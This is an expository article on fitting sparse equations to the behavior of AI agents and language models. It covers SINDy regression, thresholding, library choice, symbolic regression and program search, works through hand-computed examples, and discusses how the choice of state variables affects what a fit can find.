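# Fitting sparse dynamical models to the behavior of AI agents

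## What it means to describe an AI agent by an equation

In equation discovery, a computer searches measurements of a changing system for a short formula that predicts how the system will change next. Engineers use it on fluids, circuits and aircraft. More recently, researchers have applied it and simpler methods of the same kind to artificial intelligence, studying controllers that learned by trial and error, language models that play games, and long conversations. The best-known method, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), uses regression to build an equation from a few terms in a list of candidates. A newer approach, program search, has a language model propose short computer programs and keeps the ones that predict well.

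Before the current AI systems existed, Dale and Bhat (2018) proposed in *Equations of mind* using SINDy to find equations for human thought and social behavior. They quoted Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1992 that explanation of a changing system takes the form of "laws acting on the current state of the system". But they demonstrated the method only on simulated systems whose equations they already knew, so they could check the results. Nobody knows the correct equations for a trained AI agent. In other respects an agent is easier to study than a person, since a researcher can often restart it from the same point many times, choose its inputs and record every output.

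In this literature, an agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and selects actions. Its rule for selecting actions is called its policy, a function that maps what the agent has received to an action or to a probability for each available action. For example, a controller that balances a pole takes in the pole's angle and speed and outputs a motor force many times a second. A trained agent's policy comes from an optimization procedure rather than a programmer. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, the environment also returns a reward, a number that scores the last step.

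A language model can be described the same way with a little work. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the model from the software around it. The model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software at a minimum picks a token from those probabilities, and it may add tools or further models. In a multi-turn exchange, the software appends the user's message to a transcript, generates a reply token by token, appends the reply, and starts the next turn from the longer transcript. The network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed throughout, so the past affects later output through the changing transcript.

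### States, inputs and equations of change

FBSwiki's *System Modeling*, a web companion to a control-engineering textbook, defines the state of a system as a set of variables that summarizes its past for the purpose of predicting its future. A handout from MIT's mechanical engineering department sets a stricter condition, that the state at one moment and all inputs from then on must together determine everything the system does afterwards. An input is whatever reaches the agent from outside at a given step, such as a message, an observation or a reward. Many agents pick their actions at random from a set of probabilities. For them, the state and input need only determine the probabilities of what happens next, but knowing more of the history must not improve the prediction.

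A difference equation gives the next state from the current state and input:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)),

where x is the state, u the input and k counts the steps. Take an agent that keeps a running estimate q of how well some option pays, and corrects it by a tenth of the error after each reward r:

q(k+1) = q(k) + 0.1 × (r(k) − q(k)).

If q stands at 0.5 and a reward of 1 arrives, the estimate moves to 0.55.

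A differential equation gives the rate of change at each instant, dx/dt = f(x, u). Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, use the example of a capacitor discharging through a resistor, dV/dt = −V/(RC), where the voltage V falls at a rate proportional to itself and the resistance R and capacitance C determine how quickly. Agents that act in turns need difference equations. Differential equations suit robots and their physical surroundings, and they also approximate training runs that proceed in very small steps.

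For a plain chatbot with no memory outside the conversation, the transcript is an exact state. *Chaos in reason*, a 2026 analysis of how language models reason step by step, uses a lower-level state, a window of hidden vectors inside the network. Each new token is one time step, at which the window drops its oldest vector and adds a new one. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, a study from the same year, adds that in dialogue the system also includes the rule for writing text back into the transcript, with its speaker roles and turn order. These states are all large. A transcript can run to many thousands of tokens, and it is unrealistic to expect a one-line equation over all of them, so researchers replace the exact state with a few numbers and hope that these keep enough information about the past.

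Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, went as far as possible in this direction and used one number. They wanted to know how far a language model strays from its assigned goal as a conversation lengthens. At each turn they compared the model's probabilities for its next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the original goal, and computed the distance D between the two (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). Then they fitted

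D(k+1) − D(k) = a + b × D(k) + noise.

When b is negative, large values of D tend to shrink, and the average change is zero at the equilibrium, D = −a/b. For the open model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4 in ordinary conversations and 17.6 when the researchers added an input, in this case reminders of the goal.

The equation describes a whole conversation in one line with two coefficients. But D may not be a state, because two conversations can have the same D and contain quite different text, and the equation gives both the same forecast. Fitting the equation won't show whether it is. Prokop and Gelens (2026) point out in *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* that regression methods in general cannot establish on their own whether the data include every relevant state variable.

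### The agent, the loop and the training run

An equation fitted to a log of an agent at work might describe the agent's own response rule, or the agent and its surroundings together. A log of the agent's training would yield a third kind of equation.

When people ask how an agent behaves, they usually mean its response rule. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) define this rule for a repeated two-player game as a function that takes the agent's last move, the opponent's last move, the reward and an internal state, and returns a probability for each possible next move and an updated internal state. They fitted such functions to the moves of people and language models playing rock-paper-scissors against simple bots, with 300 rounds per game. The rule can be simpler in control problems. In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel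 and colleagues (2024) first trained a neural network as the policy, then fitted a sparse formula to it that was orders of magnitude smaller. They fitted the environment and the reward separately, so each equation described only one of the three.

An equation for the combined loop of agent and environment differs from an equation for the agent alone. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modeled agent and environment as two coupled systems that are in general jointly responsible for what the agent does. For example, let x be a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. One agent steers by u(k) = −0.3x(k) on a road where x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), so the loop obeys x(k+1) = 0.7x(k). A gentler agent steers by u(k) = −0.2x(k) on a road whose shape helps bring the vehicle back to the middle, so that x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k). This loop also obeys x(k+1)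 = 0.7x(k), so a researcher who recorded only x could not tell the agents apart. If the agents swapped roads, the first agent's loop would obey x(k+1) = 0.6x(k) and the gentler agent's would obey x(k+1) = 0.8x(k).

Conversations between language models have the same feature, with another model in place of the road. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, pairing models with copies of themselves and with each other. When each model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a distinct region of a numerical encoding of the text. When the partner was a different model, many of the replies ended up elsewhere. Claude Haiku's replies shifted little, but it shifted its partners' replies a good deal, while GPT-4.1 nano's replies shifted easily. An equation fitted to one pairing therefore describes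 that pairing, and using it to describe either model would require showing that it also holds with other partners.

The training process runs on another clock. Its state is the network's parameters w, its input at each step is a batch of data, and in the simplest version its equation is

w(k+1) = w(k) − η × g(k),

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the current batch rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Engineers wrote this rule, so there is nothing to discover in it. What remains open is whether some summary of the run, such as the error rate or the strength of a particular behavior, follows a short equation of its own. An equation of that sort would describe how one agent turns into another. It should not be confused with adaptation inside a game or a conversation, where the parameters stay put and the agent adjusts only through its memory or its transcript.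 A language model that catches on to its opponent by round 50 is still following a single response rule.

The modeler has to decide what counts as part of the agent. Reinforcement learning researchers usually treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which puts a robot's own motors outside the agent. For a language-model product, the modeler must also decide whether standing instructions and stored notes are part of the agent. If they are, editing them produces a new agent, and the old equation may no longer apply.

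### Behavior and mechanism

All these equations are, to begin with, behavioral models. In the terms of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), behavioral study works from pairs of inputs and outputs and treats the network as a black box, while mechanistic study examines the internal activations and parameters to establish how the network computes its output. The running estimate q shows why the first does not deliver the second. Written out in full, starting from zero, the same estimate is a weighted sum of past rewards:

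q(k+1) = 0.1 × (r(k) + 0.9r(k−1) + 0.81r(k−2) + …).

One network might store q and update it, while another might store nothing and recompute the sum from the whole transcript at every step. The two would behave identically for every possible sequence of rewards, so no amount of behavioral data could distinguish them. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes more generally that systems with similar outputs may rely on different internal computations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted programs may not match the causal mechanisms of the behavior.

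Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether a model of this kind explains anything. David Kaplan and Carl Craver, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011, online 2022), argued that a dynamical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the underlying mechanism. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replied with a model from neuroscience that in her view explains without fitting the mechanist framework. For AI agents, an equation that correctly forecasts when an agent will drift from its instructions is useful whether or not it counts as an explanation. But a claim about what the network computes can't rest on the equation alone and requires examining the network's internals.

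A second distinction, between held-out prediction and structural recovery, concerns behavior alone. Held-out prediction means predicting data that the researcher kept out of the fitting. Structural recovery means finding the right terms with the right coefficients. Suppose the agent reports its estimate q after every step, and every reward in the log equals 1. Then q(k+1) = 0.9q(k) + 0.1 fits the whole log perfectly, including any held-out part, although it omits the reward. When the first reward of 0 arrives with q at 0.5, the agent's estimate falls to 0.45, but the equation gives 0.55. Because more than one equation can fit the same data, good prediction on familiar inputs is weak evidence about structure. Prokop and Gelens likewise treat forecasting and identifying interactions between variables as separate goals, and rate methods on each.

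With simulated physics, a researcher can check whether a fit has recovered the right structure by comparing the fitted equation with the true one. No such equation is known for a language model, and perhaps no short one exists, so the researcher has to change the inputs and test whether the fitted terms still help predict the language model's behavior.

### Compact and checkable

A compact model has few enough terms for a person to read the equation and reason from it. SINDy's users justify searching for such models by assuming, as Li and colleagues write, that most physical systems are governed by only a few terms. That assumption may not hold for trained networks, which have enormous numbers of parameters and weren't designed to behave simply, so it has to be tested case by case. A short equation can also contain quantities that are complex to compute. The drift equation has two coefficients,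 but computing D takes the full output probabilities of two large language models at every turn. For fitted programs, Wang and colleagues balanced predictive accuracy against Halstead effort, a software engineering measure that uses the operators and operands in a piece of code to estimate how long a person would need to understand it.

A good fit alone does not make a model checkable. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) gives the fullest account of what else is needed, though it concerns models of people. It proposes that researchers state the domain of every claim about a fitted model, meaning which inputs and outputs the claim covers, over how many steps, and how the experimenter may choose the inputs. Researchers then run both the real system and the model on input sequences from that domain that were not used in the fitting, and compare the two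 distributions of behavior. The model passes if the gap stays below a stated tolerance on every test sequence, not just on average.

The worst-case condition is demanding, and any real experiment can test only a finite number of sequences. It is still worth aiming for, because a model can have excellent average accuracy and fail on a rare input that matters. Stating the domain also makes failures informative. If an equation is meant to cover conversations of up to 20 turns with occasional reminders, a failure at turn 12 shows that it is wrong, but a failure at turn 200 does not, because it falls outside the stated domain.

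Researchers want such models in addition to work on network internals because behavioral models need only inputs and outputs and produce numerical forecasts over many steps. Researchers can therefore fit them even to systems whose parameters are secret. These models also do not rely on a language model's written reasoning being a faithful account of how it reached its answer. The evidence must show whether short equations fitted to trained agents' past behavior correctly predict how those agents respond to untried inputs and, when they do, whether the equations contain the right terms.

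## How sparse regression and related searches find an equation

SINDy makes the search for an unknown function manageable by requiring it to be a weighted sum of candidate terms that the researcher lists beforehand. The terms may be nonlinear, such as x² or sin(x), but ordinary regression can still estimate the weights because they only multiply the terms. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced the method and tested it on simulated physical systems, including the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations with seven terms in total. The regression picked the correct terms from more than fifty polynomial candidates for each equation and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03% of the true values.

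### From a log to a regression

The researcher first arranges a log of the state as a table X, with one row per moment and one column per state variable. If the system runs in continuous time, the researcher then estimates how fast each variable was changing at each moment, for instance by dividing the difference between neighboring measurements by the time between them. This step amplifies measurement noise. It isn't needed for an agent that acts in turns, because the quantity to predict is the next row of the table.

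The library then becomes a matrix, Θ. Each column holds one candidate term, evaluated at every row of the log. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)*, added inputs by giving the library extra columns for u and for products of states and inputs. The regression problem is

dX/dt ≈ Θ(X, U) Ξ in continuous time, and

X(next) ≈ Θ(X, U) Ξ in discrete time,

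where U is the table of inputs and Ξ holds the coefficients, with one column for each state variable. A nonzero number in Ξ means that the term appears in that variable's equation. The inputs have to vary independently of the state. If u is itself a function of x, as when a controller reacts to what it measures, the regression cannot separate the effect of the input from the system's own dynamics. Brunton and colleagues recommend adding random noise to u, or giving the system an occasional kick.

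Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. On real data, it gives nearly every term a nonzero coefficient, so the equation is long. SINDy's standard solver, sequentially thresholded least squares, shortens it. The solver deletes every term whose coefficient has an absolute value below a threshold λ, refits the remaining terms, and repeats until there are no such terms left.

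Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *On the Convergence of the SINDy Algorithm*, proved that with n candidate terms this procedure converges within n rounds. Once a term is deleted, it never comes back. If the library matrix is rescaled and no column is an exact linear combination of the others, each round also lowers a score equal to the squared error plus λ² for each term kept. The procedure ends at a local minimum of this score, so a different selection of terms may have a lower score.

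### A worked example

Let z be an agent's stance on some proposal, from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favor). At each turn the agent receives a supportive message (u = 1) or a critical one (u = −1), and its stance follows

z(t+1) = 0.7z(t) + 0.2u(t) + 0.05.

The researcher doesn't know this rule, and has only a log of five turns that starts from z = 0. With the library {1, z, u, zu}, the regression problem looks like this:

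| t | 1 | z | u | zu | Target: z(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.025 | −1 | −0.025 | −0.1325 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.1325 | 1 | −0.1325 | 0.15725 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.15725 | 1 | 0.15725 | 0.360075 |

The numbers are exact, so we can find the four coefficients by hand. In the rows with u = 1, the target is a straight line in z. Its intercept is the constant plus the coefficient of u, which is 0.25, and its slope is the coefficient of z plus that of zu, which is 0.7. In the rows with u = −1, the intercept is the constant minus the coefficient of u, which is −0.15, and the slope is the coefficient of z minus that of zu, which is again 0.7. The constant is therefore 0.05, the coefficient of u is 0.2, the coefficient of z is 0.7, and the coefficient of zu is 0. Least squares gives the same four coefficients.

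With λ = 0.01, the solver deletes only zu, and the refit reproduces the true rule. With λ = 0.1, it also deletes the constant, because 0.05 is below the threshold. The refit on z and u alone gives

z(t+1) = 0.888z(t) + 0.219u(t).

Both coefficients are above 0.1, so the solver stops. They changed because the refit uses the z and u columns to approximate the dropped column of ones. On these five rows, the closest approximation is 3.77z + 0.39u. The refit adds 0.05 times each of these weights to the old coefficients, which raises 0.7 by 0.188 and 0.2 by 0.019.

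The shortened equation predicts different behavior from the true rule. Setting z(t+1) equal to z(t) at zero input gives the resting stance, which is 0.05/0.3 = 0.167, a mild lean in favor, under the true rule and 0 under the fitted equation. The true agent loses half of any displacement from rest in about two turns, while the fitted equation predicts about six. Under steady support the true stance settles at 0.83, but the fitted equation predicts 1.96, which is off the scale. Yet its root-mean-square error over the five turns is only 0.042, which might well pass for a decent fit. The only visible warning is that all five predictions are too low, which usually means a constant is missing.

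Repeating the fit at every threshold yields four results:

| Threshold | Fitted equation for z(t+1) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 0.7z + 0.2u + 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.888z + 0.219u | 0.042 |
| 0.20 to 0.37 | 0.367z | 0.210 |
| Above 0.37 | no terms left | 0.217 |

The equation 0.175u also has one term, and its error of 0.128 is far lower than that of 0.367z. No threshold produces it, because u starts with a smaller coefficient than z and is always removed first. The search can thus settle in a local minimum and miss a better selection of terms.

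### Choosing the threshold

Thresholding uses the size of a coefficient to judge the importance of its term, as *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows* (2026) points out. But size depends on units. If the researcher had recorded the stance on a scale from −100 to 100, the same agent would follow Z(t+1) = 0.7Z(t) + 20u(t) + 5, and a threshold of 0.1 would have recovered every term. The paper's remedy is to divide each library column by its length, the square root of its sum of squares, before thresholding. In the stance example, this raises the constant's coefficient from 0.05 to 0.112, just above the threshold, so the term is kept.

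Rescaling can make a cutoff on coefficient size unreliable. *Towards a data-scale independent regulariser for robust sparse identification of non-linear dynamics* (2026) shows that normalizing noisy data changes the coefficients arbitrarily. It proposes judging each term instead by its coefficient of variation, which is the uncertainty of the estimate relative to its value. *Balance-Guided Sparse Identification of Multiscale Nonlinear PDEs with Small-coefficient Terms* (2026) removes terms according to how much they contribute and stops when a removal more than triples the remaining error. Either method would keep the constant in the stance example, where the estimate is exact and deleting it raises the error from zero. With noisy data the margin is smaller, and both methods still need a cutoff.

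Most researchers keep the simple threshold and try many values. Brunton and colleagues suggested plotting accuracy against the number of terms and looking for the "elbow", the point after which extra terms add little accuracy. *Model selection for dynamical systems via sparse regression and information criteria* (2017) replaces this visual judgment with the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that penalizes each additional parameter. A fluid-dynamics application, *Extracting Single-Mode Rayleigh--Taylor Instability dynamics from data via SINDy* (2026), scanned thresholds from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and scored each model by its error plus a fixed penalty per term. The best-scoring equations kept 10 of 17 candidate terms in one case and 17 of 36 in another, so sparse regression does not always yield a short equation.

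Another option is cross-validation, which repeats held-out prediction with a different part of the data set aside each time. *Discovering stochastic dynamical equations from biological time series data* (2022) recommends the model at which the cross-validation error drops most as terms are added, rather than the model with the lowest error. If the errors in the table above were cross-validation errors, this rule would select the two-term equation, because the drop from 0.210 to 0.042 is the largest. It would miss the constant even though the data contain no noise.

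Choosing the model with the lowest error has the opposite weakness. In simulations of systems with built-in randomness, *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) found that cross-validation consistently kept false terms. Thresholds did little better. At low noise, a range of thresholds recovered the exact equation, but at higher noise that range disappeared, and even well-chosen thresholds often both kept false terms and dropped true ones. This is directly relevant to language models because their text is sampled. There may also be no good threshold. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019), which fitted equations to falling balls, describes cases in which lowering the threshold takes the model straight from too few terms to too many.

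### Choosing the library, and the trouble with correlated terms

A term missing from the library cannot appear in the equation, and the combination of available terms that best approximates it will take its place. This favors a large library, but polynomial libraries grow quickly: two variables have 6 terms up to degree two, while ten variables have 286 up to degree three. A large library can also make the answer ambiguous. Brunton and colleagues correctly recovered a linear system of three variables using polynomials up to degree two or three, but with degree four or five, powers of one decaying curve could add up to a good approximation of another. They advised starting with low degrees and adding higher ones step by step.

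In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy*, Arora, da Silva and Moss (2022) fitted equations to the environments of four standard control tasks, with the agent's action as the input and a threshold of only 0.0009. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they used 41 candidate terms for each of four equations but recorded only 30 time steps, so each equation had more unknowns than rows of data. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution in that case, but their solver found one because it included a ridge penalty, which favors small coefficients. The fit kept about 70 of the 164 coefficients and was good enough to train a successful controller, but it only approximated the true dynamics. In the mountain-car task, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, the fit kept 7 of 50 coefficients and the equations matched the true ones.

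Even with plenty of rows, selection goes wrong when library columns resemble each other. Suppose the researcher adds u² to the stance library. Since u is always 1 or −1, the new column is identical to the constant column. Any two coefficients that sum to 0.05 fit equally well, and a ridge penalty sets each to about 0.025. A threshold of 0.03 would have kept the constant on its own, but now it deletes both terms, and the refit returns the faulty two-term equation.

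Merely similar columns cause the same trouble when the data are noisy. *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025) explains that when the data barely distinguish a true term from a false one, small errors can give the false term the larger coefficient. The threshold may then delete the true term, which cannot return, according to Zhang and Schaeffer's result.

Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, give a striking case. They simulated one prey species x₁ and two predators, x₂ and x₃, with the prey obeying

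dx₁/dt = 0.2x₁ − 0.118x₁² − 0.1x₁x₂ − 0.2x₁x₃.

From a library of polynomials up to degree three, SINDy returned

dx₁/dt = 0.119x₁³ − 0.273x₁²x₃.

The fitted equation contains none of the four true terms. Anyone who read it as an account of what drives the prey population would conclude that the second predator, x₃, matters and the first does not. In both of their test systems, Feng and colleagues found that the false terms were strongly correlated with the true terms they displaced.

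One partial remedy is a ridge penalty. *Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (2026) notes that it steadies the coefficients when terms are strongly correlated, but the u² example shows that steady coefficients can still fall below the threshold. Another is to build the library automatically, as *AutoSINDy* (2026) does. It discards candidates whose values do not vary over the data, which on the stance log would remove u² and any column of ones. It then considers the rest from simple to complex and accepts each one only if the terms already accepted cannot nearly reproduce it. Feng and colleagues object to this kind of pruning in biology, where each term stands for a particular interaction and researchers cannot discard one merely because it resembles another. The objection seems right when the aim is structural recovery. Pruning produces a stable equation, but the preference for simple terms, rather than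 the data, determines which of two lookalikes stays. The surer remedy is to collect data in which the lookalikes differ. For u² and the constant, sending some messages of strength 0.5 would be enough.

### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches over whole formulas instead of selecting from a fixed list of terms. The researcher supplies variables and operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine, and the computer combines them into candidate formulas. It stores each formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The stance rule, 0.7z + 0.2u + 0.05, has nine nodes: two additions, two multiplications, three constants and two variables.

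The usual search method, genetic programming, imitates evolution, starting from a population of simple formulas. As Prokop and Gelens describe it, mutation replaces part of a formula with a random new part, recombination swaps parts between two formulas, and selection keeps formulas with lower error or greater simplicity. Many programs also tune each new formula's constants numerically, so that selection doesn't discard a good structure because of a poor constant. PySR, an efficient open-source implementation by Miles Cranmer, evolves several populations in parallel and handles each state variable separately.

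The output is a list of formulas known as a Pareto front, each of which is more accurate than every simpler formula found. If only addition and multiplication are allowed, the front for the stance data includes these:

| Nodes | Formula for z(t+1) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.132 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.175u | 0.128 |
| 5 | z + 0.225u | 0.044 |
| 9 | 0.7z + 0.2u + 0.05 | 0 |

The search can find 0.175u, which thresholding missed. It also finds a new wrong answer, z + 0.225u, which describes an agent that holds any stance forever without input. This formula counts as simple in the search because a coefficient of exactly 1 needs no node, whereas SINDy counts terms and so gives it no advantage. How a method measures simplicity therefore affects which mistakes it makes.

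The researcher still has to choose a model from the front. Ziaei Bideh and Gryak (2026), in *LLM-ODE*, choose the one with the largest gain in accuracy per added unit of complexity, among models that meet a minimum accuracy. Without that minimum, applying the same rule to the squared errors of the stance data would select z + 0.225u. With exact data, the researcher can easily avoid this mistake by choosing the only formula in the table with zero error. No formula reaches zero error on noisy data, so it is harder to recognize when the rule has selected the wrong model.

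### Program search

Program search keeps the evolutionary loop but uses a language model to write the new candidates. The model receives some of the best candidates so far, often with their scores, and proposes improved versions. Ordinary software then fits the numerical constants in each proposal, measures its error, and keeps or discards it. The language model therefore only has to propose the structure of each candidate, not the values of its coefficients.

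Ziaei Bideh and Gryak applied this loop to formulas for differential equations. Each prompt listed eight earlier formulas, sorted from worst to best, with the letter C in place of every constant, and asked for three better ones. Four populations evolved for 200 rounds, producing 2,400 proposed formulas from 800 prompts for each state variable. Every five rounds, the populations exchanged some formulas and each dropped the weaker half of its formulas. The prompts left out the names and physical meaning of the variables because the language model might otherwise have reproduced a textbook equation instead of finding it in the data.

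Some searches look for full programs instead of formulas, so candidates can also contain conditions, loops and memory. Wang and colleagues used one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to obtain their models of rock-paper-scissors players. Suppose the agent in the stance example ignored any critical message that came right after two others. A program can express this with a counter and an if-statement, whereas SINDy could do so only if the researcher had supplied a column for it. But searching over programs requires more data. The five-turn log has no run of three critical messages, so the program with the extra condition fits it exactly as well as the plain equation does. The researcher can choose between them only by preferring shorter programs or running a new experiment.

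### What each method assumes, costs and can miss

Ziaei Bideh and Gryak compared the three approaches on 91 simulated systems with one to four state variables. They counted a system as discovered if the fitted model accurately predicted a second trajectory from a different starting point. The table shows how many systems each method predicted with a normalized squared error below 0.001. The last three rows show results for their own method with three different language models.

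| Method | 1 variable (23 systems) | 2 variables (28) | 3 variables (22) | 4 variables (18) | All (91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy | 12 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 29 |
| PySR | 16 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Search with Ministral | 16 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 29 |
| Search with Olmo | 18 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| Search with Qwen | 17 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 32 |

Ziaei Bideh and Gryak conclude that search guided by a language model beats ordinary genetic programming, and the totals support that. The comparison with SINDy is closer to a draw. SINDy did best on systems with two and three variables but fell behind on those with one and four. Its settings may have hurt its results, because the only thresholds tried were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which were likely to drop true terms with coefficients under 0.05, as happened to the constant in the stance example. The three language models were also fairly small open ones, with 14 to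 32 billion parameters, and stronger models might propose better formulas. A more basic limit is that the test scored only prediction, not whether each method recovered the structure of the true equations.

Of these methods, SINDy assumes the most. The researcher must name all the relevant terms in advance, and the unknown coefficients can only multiply those terms. An ordinary polynomial library cannot exactly represent an agent whose response levels off as u/(K + u), with K unknown. SINDy needs little computation because each fit is a series of small regressions, so a researcher can repeat it at many thresholds and on many subsets of the data to see which terms recur. It typically fails by dropping small but important terms or by substituting one correlated term for another.

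Symbolic regression needs only a set of operations, and a term like u/(K + u) poses no special difficulty. But its search is far larger, and much of it is wasted on equivalent formulas written in different ways. Prokop and Gelens also describe it as prone to overfitting and sensitive to noise. Because the search is partly random, two runs may return different formulas, and failing to find a good one does not show that none exists.

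Program search assumes the least about the form of the rule, but it relies on the language model to propose plausible rules. This helps when the agent follows a familiar pattern, such as the running estimate of a reward found in many textbooks. It could be a drawback if a trained network behaves in a way that nobody has written down, because the language model may seldom propose anything like it. Program search is also the slowest of the three methods per candidate and usually needs specialized hardware. Conditions inside a program make its constants harder to fit, since the error can jump when a constant crosses the point where a condition switches.

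Correlated terms are a problem for all three methods. If two structures give the same predictions on every recorded step, they are equally accurate, so the choice between them depends on how the method measures simplicity. All three methods also take the columns of the log as given, and will return an equation in z even if z is not a full state.

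## Choosing the state: behavior, text and internal activations

Physical systems often have variables that people settled on long before anyone used a computer to search for equations. Li and colleagues use the example of a discharging capacitor, whose voltage can be read directly with a meter and determines what the circuit does next. A pendulum has an angle and a speed. Such variables seem obvious only because earlier scientists found them. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) note that placing the sun at the center transformed the study of planetary motion.

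For most trained agents, nobody has worked out which few variables matter. A controller that balances a pole is close to the physical case because its observations are already an angle and a speed. For a language model, the exact state is a transcript or a window of vectors, and neither identifies the few numbers that matter. The researcher has to choose them, and the choice affects how much of the past the state retains and how short the equation can be.

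### What can serve as a state

| Candidate | Where it comes from | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | The agent's outputs, or many repeats of the same situation | Anything that affects later choices but not the present one |
| A score computed from text | A formula or another model that rates each reply | Whatever the score does not measure |
| A summary of the conversation so far | Counts, averages or a short written digest | Details and the order of events |
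| Internal activations, reduced to a few dimensions | The network's hidden vectors | Directions that vary little but affect the output, and the vectors of earlier tokens |

Action probabilities have the clearest meaning because they are the agent's behavior. With a language model, a researcher can also obtain probabilities by asking it a question. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) posed a true-or-false question about a piece of misinformation at each step of a model's reasoning and computed P(True)/(P(True) + P(False)), which ranges from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance. Such a question should be put to a copy of the conversation, because otherwise it becomes part of the transcript and changes what follows. But an agent's current probabilities may not determine its future ones. Two agents may both cooperate with probability 0.9 and still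 react differently to the next betrayal if one of them has already been betrayed several times.

Text scores, such as the stance ratings in studies of model networks, can be used even when the models' internals are secret. They can also smooth the data. *Chaos in reason* compared pairs of runs using both hidden vectors and sentence embeddings, which are numerical encodings of whole sentences produced by a separate network. The hidden vectors separated abruptly as soon as the runs differed by one token, while the embeddings separated more gradually. A smoother variable is easier to fit, but it shows less precisely when the runs diverged.

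A summary can store memory explicitly, for instance as the number of critical messages so far, but the researcher has to guess which features matter. Activations require less guessing about content, but there are far too many of them. A single hidden vector has 1,536 numbers in a small model and 5,120 in a medium-sized one. Researchers usually reduce this number with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps the first few. However, this method would discard a direction that hardly varies, even if it determines the next action. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) also warns that coarse summaries of a trajectory can smooth out structure at particular steps and layers.

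### The same system with a short or a long equation

Suppose a variable z decays toward zero at a rate equal to its size. Writing z' for dz/dt, its equation has one term:

z' = −z.

Now suppose the instrument records w = exp(z) instead. By the chain rule, w' = exp(z) × z' = −wz, and since z = ln w,

w' = −w ln w.

The system is the same, and w holds exactly as much information as z. But a polynomial library contains no logarithm, so SINDy can only approximate the right-hand side. The cubic that matches it most closely at the resting point, w = 1, is

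w' ≈ 1/3 + w/2 − w² + w³/6.

This cubic equation has four terms, none of which corresponds to anything in the system. It works well near the resting point. At w = 2, it gives a rate of −1.33, and the true rate is −1.39. But if w starts above about 5.4, the equation predicts that w will grow without limit, whereas in the true system w always returns to 1.

The same problem arises for agents as soon as the state is a probability. Take an agent with probability p of cooperating, and let L = ln(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds. Suppose every friendly message (u = 1) raises the log-odds by 1, so that L(k+1) = L(k) + u(k). In terms of the probability, the same rule is

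p(k+1) = p(k)e^u(k) / (1 − p(k) + p(k)e^u(k)).

One friendly message raises p from 0.5 to 0.73, but from 0.9 only to 0.96. The agent therefore becomes less responsive as it becomes more cooperative if an analyst measures p, but its responsiveness stays constant if the analyst measures L. Both descriptions are correct, so sparsity depends on the coordinates and library as well as the system. A failed search for a short equation may only mean that the researcher recorded the wrong function of the right variable. Champion and colleagues see no reason to expect measurements of a modern system to happen to be in the right coordinates.

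### Missing memory

Changing coordinates keeps all the information, but leaving out a state variable loses some, and adding more functions of the remaining variables won't bring it back. Suppose an agent has a stance z and a memory m of recent messages, and the log shows only z and the messages u:

m(t+1) = 0.5m(t) + u(t)

z(t+1) = 0.7z(t) + 0.1m(t).

If z is 0.2, the next stance is 0.24 when m = 1 and 0.04 when m = −1. A regression on z alone treats this difference as noise, although earlier messages determine it exactly.

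Here the researcher can repair the model by adding earlier values to the library. Eliminating m from the two equations gives

z(t+2) = 1.2z(t+1) − 0.35z(t) + 0.1u(t).

This equation is exact. The coefficient 1.2 is the sum of the two decay factors, 0.7 and 0.5, and 0.35 is their product. The agent never uses its old stance, though the equation is easy to misread as showing that the agent exaggerates its latest stance and then corrects for the one before.

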